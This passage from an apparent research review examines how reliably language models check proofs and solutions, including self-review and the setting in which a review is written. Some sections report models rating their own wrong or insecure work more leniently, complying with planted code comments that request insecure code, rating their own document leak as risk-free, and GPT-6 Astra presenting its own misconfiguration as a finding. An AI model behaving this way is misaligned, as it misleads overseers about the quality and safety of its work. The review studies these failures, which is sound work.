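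Giving reviewers more time to reason helped. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its balanced F1 for steps rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not meaningfully improve its results. This fits the earlier argument about shared blind spots, but a majority vote also discards any error that only a minority of reviews notice, such as three out of 16.

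Marking a step wrong if any run flags it keeps errors that only a minority of runs find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tested this rule by running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini eight times with a plain prompt on each Hard2Verify solution. The eight runs together found around 90% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5 found in a single run, but every extra run can also add false alarms. The paper's own method rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks with stated premises and conclusions, then checks each block separately. It found about as many wrong steps as the plain prompt and flagged 28% fewer correct ones.

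Telling a reviewer to be stricter is a less reliable remedy. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a prompt designed for ProcessBench that tells the reviewer to be as critical as possible. The prompt did not improve Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on Hard2Verify. Training appears to help more, at least for small models. In *LeanPRM* (2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues report gains on Hard2Verify after training reviewers on step labels derived from Lean.

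### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing models on university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and 67.7% of the proofs passed. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using marking guides that the experts had refined.

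Gonzalez and colleagues report the false acceptance rate, which they call the "leniency rate". It was 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of the seven models, and 75% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, so it must have passed about 91% of those the experts passed. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.4, the same as in the worked example at the start. The same calculation gives 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick.

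A reviewer can match the experts' overall pass rate while disagreeing with them about many individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, which was closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other reviewer's rate. But it passed 40% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12% of those they passed. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

The errors also varied by subject, which a single error rate for mathematics would hide. In combinatorics, where proofs often require constructing a new object, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 too low, which Gonzalez and colleagues attribute to the models penalising proofs for leaving standard steps implicit, something the experts accepted. Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more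 mathematical typesetting. GPT-5.2 Pro did not, and giving it a stricter marking guide barely changed how well its scores tracked the experts'.

Newer reviewers still have this problem. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems and had experts analyse each one in full. The experts separated fatal errors, which break the proof, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. The reviewing models had to give a verdict on each proof and explain it. Another model then compared each explanation with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

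| Reviewer | Correct proofs approved | Wrong proofs approved | Likelihood ratio of approval | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 27% | 3.0 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 2.7 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 45% | 2.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 1.8 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 1.6 | 35% |

These false acceptance rates are probably higher than the same models would have on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model review each proof several times and dropped those that were easy for it to judge, so plausible but doubtful proofs are overrepresented. Stronger models have also come out since the study appeared in July 2026. Even so, the ranking shows that solving ability isn't sufficient for good reviewing, though it may be necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best solvers in the study,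 ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on undergraduate problems and level with it on doctoral ones, yet it approved twice as many wrong proofs.

The last column shows how often the reviewer adequately explained what was wrong. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs but gave an adequate reason for only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete explanations. Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer wrong proofs, but gave an adequate reason for more than nine in ten of those it rejected.

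Requiring the right reason hardly changes the results for correct proofs. GPT-5.5 approves 79% of them with or without the requirement. A sound proof has no fatal error to find, so a reviewer can match the experts' analysis whether it worked through the proof or skimmed it. It is therefore much easier to use expert labels to detect a correct rejection made for the wrong reason than a correct approval made without careful checking.

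### Research-level proofs

A reviewer of a research proof may not know the field well enough to recognise a false statement. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tests reviewers on 21 model-written proofs from the First Proof challenge, 11 valid and 10 flawed. A reviewer had to reach the right verdict and, for a flawed proof, identify a faulty step. The figures below are averages over three runs.

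| Method | Failures on 11 valid proofs | Failures on 10 flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, told to be strict | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 |
| Strict step-level method | 3 | 0 |

The plain reviewers repeatedly approved a formal, well-organised proof that contained false mathematics, and they rejected valid proofs over gaps that weren't there or notation that is standard in the field. The strict method has the reviewer expand each step and list what the step uses from the proof, what it takes from outside sources and which elementary rules it applies. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise citation, and the reviewer must check that its conditions hold.

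This caught every flawed proof but also rejected three valid ones. One disputed proof divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix that is stated only to be positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and dividing by them fails. Experts in the area assume that these matrices have positive diagonals, so they accepted the proof.

The evidence for the strict method is weak. It classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the reviewer that simply read one sentence at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The study's author suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussion of these problems. That is plausible, but a good prompt and a better model could also explain the result. Such overlap with training data makes public benchmarks less useful for testing new reviewers.

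It helps to know what kinds of mistakes reviewers face here. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the errors that the First Proof mathematicians had described into four types:

- **Citation fabrication.** The solver cites a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
- **Premise smuggling.** The solver asserts a substantial claim without proof or citation, often calling it standard.
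- **Silent reformulation.** The solver proves an easier statement than the one posed.
- **Compatibility gaps.** The solver constructs pieces that work locally but never shows that they fit together.

A reviewer can look up a citation, but a false premise presented as a known result is harder to catch. One First Proof question asked whether two probability measures were equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The answer was no, but a solver concluded that they were equivalent. It relied on a false claim that it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and every later step followed correctly.

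Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the original challenge. They confirmed no fabricated citations but found a smuggled premise in all eight proofs. An automated check caught the problem in four by searching for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asking a model to judge each match. In the other four, the solver had typically applied a real theorem or a familiar manipulation where its conditions did not hold, without using any such phrase. The sample is tiny and covers only three questions, but it shows why checking references isn't enough.

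A reviewer that judges every step correctly can still miss the last two types of error. If the solver has changed the question, the steps may all be valid but prove a different statement. If two local constructions don't fit together, the error lies in a step that the solver never wrote. Besides judging each step, a reviewer needs to check that the proof establishes the right statement and that nothing is missing.

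*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests reviews of 16 solutions from the second First Proof round, 13 flawed and three correct, with 24 distinct errors taken from referee reports. A reported problem counted only if it matched one a referee had described. One plain review by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the problems it reported were ones that referees had raised. Repeating the plain review hardly increased the share of errors found. The paper's block-by-block method found 66% in one run, with similar precision, and 71% after repeated runs. The new format seems to have exposed some errors that rereading did not, although the difference on the first run is only about three errors.

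The same researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. Even with eight runs, the model missed around 40% of the known errors. The papers probably contain other, undisclosed mistakes, which make the number of false alarms uncertain but don't affect the count of known errors missed.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on theorems from research in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 produced proofs through a discussion between a solver and a reviewer. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs, and all were correct. Ten is too few to establish high precision, because even if a quarter of the system's accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about once in 18 attempts. The result also doesn't separate the reviewer's contribution from the solver's.

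### When experts disagree

All of these error rates depend on the experts' verdicts being correct. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how closely experts agree with one another. They produced 48 candidate solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by altering correct proofs so that they would lose particular marks. They planted these errors, unlike those in Hard2Verify, but designed them to be subtle and to leave the proofs looking convincing.

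Two experts grading solutions from 0 to 7 gave the same grade to 58% of them and came within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more heavily. No model reached 0.70 against the experts' grades, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. The best model reached 0.53 without either. This is closer to ordinary review, where no correct proof is available for comparison.

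With the reference material, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.35 points too many in a single grading, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Of the four models the researchers examined in detail, DeepSeek came closest to the experts, with an agreement of 0.59 in a single grading and 0.64 when the researchers used the most common of 16 grades for each solution. So a good grader with a marking scheme could reproduce much of the experts' ranking, but some graders still accepted the convincing false proofs far too often.

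Disagreement between experts limits how precisely a benchmark can measure a good reviewer. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% when graders mark competition proofs right or wrong. Two graders who each make independent mistakes on 5% of proofs would agree about that often. Suppose one such grader labels 1,000 proofs for a benchmark, and a perfect reviewer judges the same proofs. If 500 are correct, the grader wrongly fails 25 and rightly fails 475, so the perfect reviewer appears to approve 5% of the wrong proofs. If 900 are correct, the grader wrongly fails 45 and rightly fails 95, so the perfect reviewer appears to approve 32%. Reviewers therefore become harder to evaluate as solvers improve, because mistaken labels make up a larger share of the proofs marked wrong.

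Using several graders reduces this noise. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned two experts to each problem where possible and had a third settle disagreements. The First Proof test above kept only solutions on which all the referees agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

Some disagreements are about standards rather than facts, and adding more graders can't settle them. In Hard2Verify, a harmless slip of notation can make a whole solution wrong, whereas Kong and colleagues would call the slip recoverable and count the proof as valid. A strict reviewer could therefore do well on the first benchmark and badly on the second with the same verdicts. Before using a published error rate, a reader needs to know whether it reflects the standard of correctness they care about.

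### Reviewing their own solutions

Most of these verdicts are about another model's work. In Hard2Verify, only GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed any of their own solutions. They did so in a fresh context, so the results don't cover a model that reviews a proof straight after writing it.

Pandit and colleagues compared how the three models judged each solver's work. GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to approve correct steps in their own solutions than in the others'. The difference was sizeable for Gemini, which approved 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's. A model may be able to follow arguments in its own style more easily. The lower rate of false rejections in self-review doesn't show that approvals are more reliable.

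Gemini also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, which Pandit and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions too, so Gemini's mistakes may simply have been subtle. All three reviewers caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions, including Claude, which was a weak reviewer overall.

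In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues found that reviewers changed the scores of solvers from their own model family by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the quality of each proof and each reviewer's general strictness. This is good evidence against strong favouritism in scoring, but it doesn't rule out shared blind spots. A reviewer could miss errors that models in its family tend to make without much changing the average score over correct and flawed proofs. Testing for this requires comparing a model's reviews of its own wrong solutions with reviews of the same solutions by an equally capable model from another family.

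## Experiments on who reviews whom

Research on self-review grew out of work on self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. In 2023, the Reflexion paper described an "emergent property of self-reflection" in language models, and the Self-Refine paper argued that a model can often improve a poor first answer with its own feedback. Jie Huang and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics, common-sense questions and factual questions, and concluded that models could not yet correct their own reasoning. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) replaced the model's self-review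 with a checking program. This improved the answers, and most of the improvement remained when they removed the criticism and kept only the program's verdicts.

Kamoi and colleagues trace part of the early success of self-correction to unfair comparisons. Some systems used the correct answer while revising, which isn't available in practice. Others started from weak first answers, so a better original prompt might have brought the same improvement. Self-correction did work on a few suitable tasks, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer separately. It also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and after training on large amounts of data. They think self-correction is limited mainly by the feedback, which this report calls the review.

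### Replacing the reviewer with a program

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem whose solutions a program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem described in unrelated words.

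GPT-4 proposed a solution and reviewed it in a separate query. If it approved the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise, GPT-4 received the criticism with all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second arrangement, a program reviewed the solutions and reported the first error it found. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the researchers repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

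| Task (100 problems each) | Single attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Program reports first error | No feedback, 15 attempts | No feedback, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

With 25 attempts, asking the same question again beat detailed feedback on three of the four tasks. It also kept the prompts short, because they did not include past failures. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached 60% success when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error, so an accurate critique can help considerably.

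Self-review made three of the four results worse, in at least one case because the reviewer was too strict rather than too lenient. In a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and approved 25 of 382 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval was about 0.65, so an approval was slight evidence that the colouring was wrong. A solver that had found a correct colouring would usually have to replace it, often with a worse one. On Blocksworld, where self-review helped, GPT-4 approved 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.6.

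The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because the self-review loop ended with only 3% of the problems solved. GPT-4's verdicts had a likelihood ratio of about 7.6, so even if only 5% of its attempts were correct, about 29% of the attempts it approved should have been correct. Either the later attempts were much worse than the first, or the error rates from the separate test did not apply to the answers in the loop. Both possibilities are reasons to test a reviewer inside the system that will use it.

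### Verifier gain

These experiments compared a model with a perfect checker. Lu and colleagues instead compared models with one another, which is closer to the choice most users have. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have had only general training on text, and others had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

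All 37 models answered questions from nine datasets: two of school and competition mathematics, three of logic puzzles and calculation, and four of common sense or subject knowledge. The main comparison of reviewers used only the 21 post-trained models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. A reviewer received a problem and a model's answer to it, reasoned in writing and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers averaged the results separately for self-review, review of other models in the same family, and cross-family review. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both come from Alibaba but count as separate families here, so some cross-family pairs are closely related.

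Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of approval − solver accuracy.

Suppose a solver answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer approves 54 of the correct answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 approved answers, 54 are correct, so the precision is 77% and the gain is 17 percentage points. A reviewer that approves everything has a precision of 60% and a gain of zero.

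Verifier gain estimates the improvement from discarding each rejected answer and asking the solver for another. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate by running the process on all 144 pairings of 12 smaller models, with up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

The two quantities can still differ. A solver might always answer half the questions correctly and always get the other half wrong. A competent reviewer will approve more answers from the first half, so the gain is positive. But asking again cannot help with the second half, because the solver never produces a correct answer to approve. Verifier gain therefore measures the improvement from trying again less directly than it measures how much better the approved answers are, which is what someone relying on an approval wants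 to know.

### Self-review against other pairings

For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest models in the study, self-review produced almost no gain. Reviewing other models in the same family produced a little more, and reviewing models from other families produced the most. Better solvers did not gain more from reviewing themselves, although their verdicts were more accurate overall.

The false acceptance rates show a similar split. As a model's solving accuracy rose, it approved more of the wrong answers that it or its family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Larger models rejected fewer correct answers, but their false acceptance rates changed less consistently and often rose. A buyer comparing reviewers by accuracy alone could miss a rise in false acceptance.

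Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the solvers and reviewers were by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of their solutions to the same problems. The more a reviewer's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it approved. This held for 24 pairs within families and 108 pairs across them, and the gain from cross-family review fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability one model assigned to the other's text, showed the same trend.

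The researchers interpret this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the reviewer's own. The pattern is consistent with shared blind spots, but two other effects could produce much of it.

Part of the difference in gain is arithmetic. If p is the solver's accuracy and L is the likelihood ratio of an approval, then

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1)).

At L = 4, a reviewer adds 30 points to the accuracy of a solver that is right half the time, but only 7 points to that of one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model reviewing itself only sees solutions from an accurate solver, whereas in cross-family review it also sees solutions from many weaker ones. Its gain would therefore be smaller in self-review even if its approvals were equally strong evidence in both cases.

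This doesn't explain the false acceptance rates, which do not depend on the solver's accuracy in the same way. These rates may reflect how hard the problems are. A strong model's wrong answers come mostly from problems that are too hard for it, and its reviews of those problems are also likely to be poor. A weaker model makes many mistakes on easy problems, which a strong reviewer can catch. Similarity between solver and reviewer is confounded in the same way, because two strong models probably write more alike than a strong model and a weak one.

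Averages over many pairs can't separate these explanations, because the solver and an equally capable outsider don't review the same wrong answers. The averages do support Lu and colleagues' advice to choose a reviewer whose solutions differ from the solver's and not to rely on a strong reasoning model to filter its own answers. It remains uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the difference in family and how much from the mix of strong and weak solvers.

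The gains from review also varied by task, and were larger on Sudoku, logic problems and both mathematics datasets than on questions of knowledge. A reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the solver to judge a claim about chemistry, but not to check a finished Sudoku. Gains were also small on matrix multiplication. The randomised test of matrix products described earlier is a shortcut for checking these answers, although Lu and colleagues say that there is none. The reviewers probably didn't use it, which suggests that a prompt or tool that supplies the right check could help on such tasks.

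### Models that already check while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain so little from self-review: they may already have checked their work while solving the problem. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and often stops to test a step or try another approach. If it has already caught the errors it is able to catch, it will find few more in a further review.

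Phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two families that rarely used such phrases gained more from reviewing their own solutions. This could explain why an earlier study by Song and colleagues, which used older models, found that the benefit of self-review grew as models received more training.

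The effects of post-training fit the same account. It raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models approved more of their own wrong answers than the base models had, and gained less from self-review. Yet the post-trained models, especially Qwen3, were better at reviewing other families. Those other solvers stayed largely the same, so a change in who was being reviewed can't alone explain the improvement. Post-training seems to have made the models better reviewers in general while removing the easier errors from their own work.

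*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained two versions of each of three models, one only to produce answers and the other only to judge whether its own answers were correct. Across six benchmarks, the versions trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and sometimes better. For one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the version trained to judge did better on all six. If learning to review improves a model's first answer, a separate review afterwards may well find less to correct.

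The models that had practised judging also wrote much shorter workings, which the researchers attribute to a better sense of when an answer needs checking. A model could therefore check more effectively while writing "wait" less often, so counting such phrases is a doubtful measure of how much checking it does. Lu and colleagues also compared only four model families, which differ in many ways besides their use of these phrases. A more direct test would stop the same model from checking while it solves and see whether its later self-review becomes more useful.

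Both explanations may be true. Checking while solving would act as a first review, leaving mostly errors the model tends to miss. Its approval in a later self-review would then be weak evidence that the answer is right, even though the earlier checking makes the first answer more likely to be right.

### Choosing among its own answers

A model can also use self-review to choose among several attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem eight times and then used its own judgement to select an answer. At least one attempt was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model selected a correct answer on only 36 (41.9%).

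Jain calculates that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible improvement. If that improvement is measured from the average accuracy of a single attempt, that accuracy was about 35%, or 30 problems, and self-review added about six correct answers and missed another eleven. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement. Self-review helped both models, but neither came close to choosing as well as a perfect checker.

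Choosing among several attempts requires an accurate reviewer. Suppose only one of eight attempts is correct, and the reviewer approves 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in the worked example at the start. On average, it will approve nearly three of the seven wrong answers. If the system picks at random among the approved attempts, and the verdicts are independent, it will choose the correct one about 29% of the time. That is more than twice the 12.5% expected by chance, but most choices will still be wrong. Majority voting did not solve the problem in Jain's experiment, since a correct answer that appears once can lose to a wrong one that appears several times.

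The experiment also compared self-selection with selection by outside reviewers. A stronger model from another family did 3.5 percentage points better, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse, differences of three and two problems out of 86. These results are consistent with the sensible view that an outside reviewer must also be competent, but they can't establish how strong it needs to be. Jain reports that the gap between finding and choosing a correct answer widens with ability, but this is based on only two models.

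*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. Solving accuracy is a useful baseline because a model reviewing its own answers can match it by approving all of them. If its verdicts are less accurate than that, it rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. The verdicts may still carry some information, but anyone who took each one at face value would do better to assume that every answer was right. The study also found that giving reviewers explicit criteria improved their accuracy, so part of the weakness may come from a vague request to check the work.

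### Preferring its own output

Essays, designs and research plans often have no single correct answer, so a reviewer has to judge their quality, and models can favour what they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that models scored their own texts above those of other models or people by more than human judgements warranted. Further training that changed how well a model recognised its own writing also changed this preference, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause. When the researchers swapped the labels that said who had written each text, some models reversed their preference on some datasets, so in those cases they were responding to the label at least as much as to the text.

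Favouring solutions from one's own model family is a different problem from failing to notice errors. The reviewers that Gonzalez and colleagues tested on university proofs showed almost no such favouritism, yet approved many wrong proofs.

Recent models also struggle most with open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from daily work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

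An earlier round of the same project shows how a self-review can go wrong even when the calculations are correct. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Recalculating the 22% would only have confirmed the figure. The reviewer needed to check why the answers were missing, and GPT-6 Astra had already given the wrong explanation.

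### Two models reviewing each other's proofs

Not every comparison finds that models are worse at reviewing their own work. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models check 300 proofs in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". The proofs use a small formal language with explicit rules. Half are correct, and a program checked which ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 wrote some of the proofs and were also among the reviewers.

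| Reviewer | Accuracy on Gemini's proofs | Accuracy on o3's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 89% |
| o3 | 92% | 81% |

Gemini judged its own proofs about as accurately as o3's, while o3 was clearly less accurate on its own proofs than on Gemini's. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find no compelling evidence of bias in self-review. Gemini's result supports their conclusion and is evidence against the claim that a model always reviews its own work badly.

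The figures for o3 are less reassuring. Its lower accuracy on its own proofs could mean either that it was too harsh or that it approved too many of its own mistakes, and the false acceptance rates point to the second. o3 approved its own wrong proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini's, while Gemini approved its own 10 points less often than o3's. Neither difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.066 for o3 and 0.65 for Gemini), and the numbers of wrong proofs were small. The data therefore can't show or rule out a large bias in o3.

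Both models in the table reviewed both sets of proofs, which allows a comparison that averages over families could not provide. Mean accuracy was 86% when the models reviewed their own proofs and 90.5% when they reviewed each other's. Each reviewer and each set of proofs appears once in each mean, so overall differences in ability and difficulty cancel out. The remaining 4.5-point disadvantage for self-review is all due to o3. With two models and a small sample, this is more useful as an example of how to run the experiment than as a reliable estimate of the effect.

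Formal proofs may also be a favourable case for self-review. Their rules are explicit, so a model can check a step against them without judging whether an unstated argument works. Even so, reviewers varied widely in strictness. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, although half were correct, while Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84%. DeepSeek-V3, like GPT-4 on graph colouring, shows that weak reviewers sometimes reject too much. Unfamiliar notation may lead some of them to do so.

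Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often made a false step in a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it in isolation. This is some of the best evidence that self-review could work, because the models could recognise errors they had missed while writing the proof. It also means that a model's success in reviewing itself may depend on what else is in its context. An experimenter can test this only by keeping the work and the reviewer fixed and changing the rest of the context.

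## Experiments on the setting in which a review is written

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that divide it into turns and label each one as the user's, the model's own, a tool's output, or the developer's general instructions (the system message). When a model reviews its work straight after writing it, the work is in the model's own turn, after everything that led up to it. In a fresh-context review, the work is in a user's turn at the start of a new conversation. Several experiments keep the work the same and change only where it appears, so any change in the verdict must come from the setting.

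### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models go easier on work that appears to be their own. They compared three layouts across ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

- **Fresh context.** A user's message in a new conversation contains the work, and the model rates it.
- **Same reply.** The model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.
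- **Later turn.** The work stands in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one experiment, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the benchmark's tests, which gave firm ground truth about which patches worked.

They summarise the ratings with a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three passing patches are rated 9, 8 and 7, and three failing ones 5, 3 and 2. Every passing patch is rated above every failing one, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a point to every rating leaves the AUROC at 1, and a user could cancel the leniency by raising the approval threshold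 by one point. But adding three points to the failing patches alone, which makes them 8, 6 and 5, lowers the AUROC to 0.83, and no approval threshold then separates the two groups.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Out of 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong patch, the ratings therefore put about 1, 8 and 11 in the wrong order, respectively. The AUROC fell because self-review raised the scores of wrong patches more than those of correct ones.

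The bias also affected judgements of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code repositories that looked like maintainers' notes but asked for insecure code, and kept the patches in which the model had complied. In one of these settings, a reviewer was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout presented it as the reviewer's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. The opposite reversal also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

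Changing only the stated author, while keeping the work in the user's message, usually moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Telling a model that another model wrote the work is therefore a poor substitute for starting a new conversation.

The actual author of the work mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in layouts that presented the patches as Claude's own. That comparison changes the reviewer as well as the author, but comparisons across many pairs of models also found the largest bias when a model reviewed its own patches. The researchers infer that models somehow recognise their own work. On essays that the reviewers had not written, only three of the ten models became more lenient on average when the layout attributed the essay to them. However, the position of the work can affect a review even when the reviewer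 did not produce the work. In a set of prewritten computer-use scenarios, some models lowered their risk ratings for actions they had never chosen.

A test that measures a self-reviewer's error rates on a fixed set of labelled solutions can miss the bias entirely if other models wrote the solutions. If it does, an approval threshold chosen from the test will let through more wrong work than planned. Error rates from benchmarks such as Hard2Verify, where the reviewer sees each proof in a fresh context, may likewise be too low for a model that reviews a proof straight after writing it.

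Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code and found no consistent change in the bias in its ratings.

The effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. An AUROC of 0.99 suggests that the failing patches were easy to recognise in a fresh context, whereas reviewers of difficult proofs miss many errors in any setting. The conversations were also short, and only the patch-correctness test had ground truth. In the risk tests, a lower rating shows that the layout changed the judgement, but does not always show that the judgement became less accurate.

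Showing models their earlier answer also makes them less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models advice after a first answer and asked them to answer again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when the first one was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. Further tests suggested that the models were not simply copying the visible answer. These averages combine different kinds of advice, so changing less often was not always a mistake.

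### The self-correction blind spot

A model might miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model has to continue a response that already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response, lack of knowledge can't explain why it missed its own error.

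The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in each condition:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97.4% of the errors in the user's message and 65.5% of those in its own turn, a blind spot of 33%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, recovered from 65.2% and 1.9%, respectively, a blind spot of 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

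Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

| Questions | Error in model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
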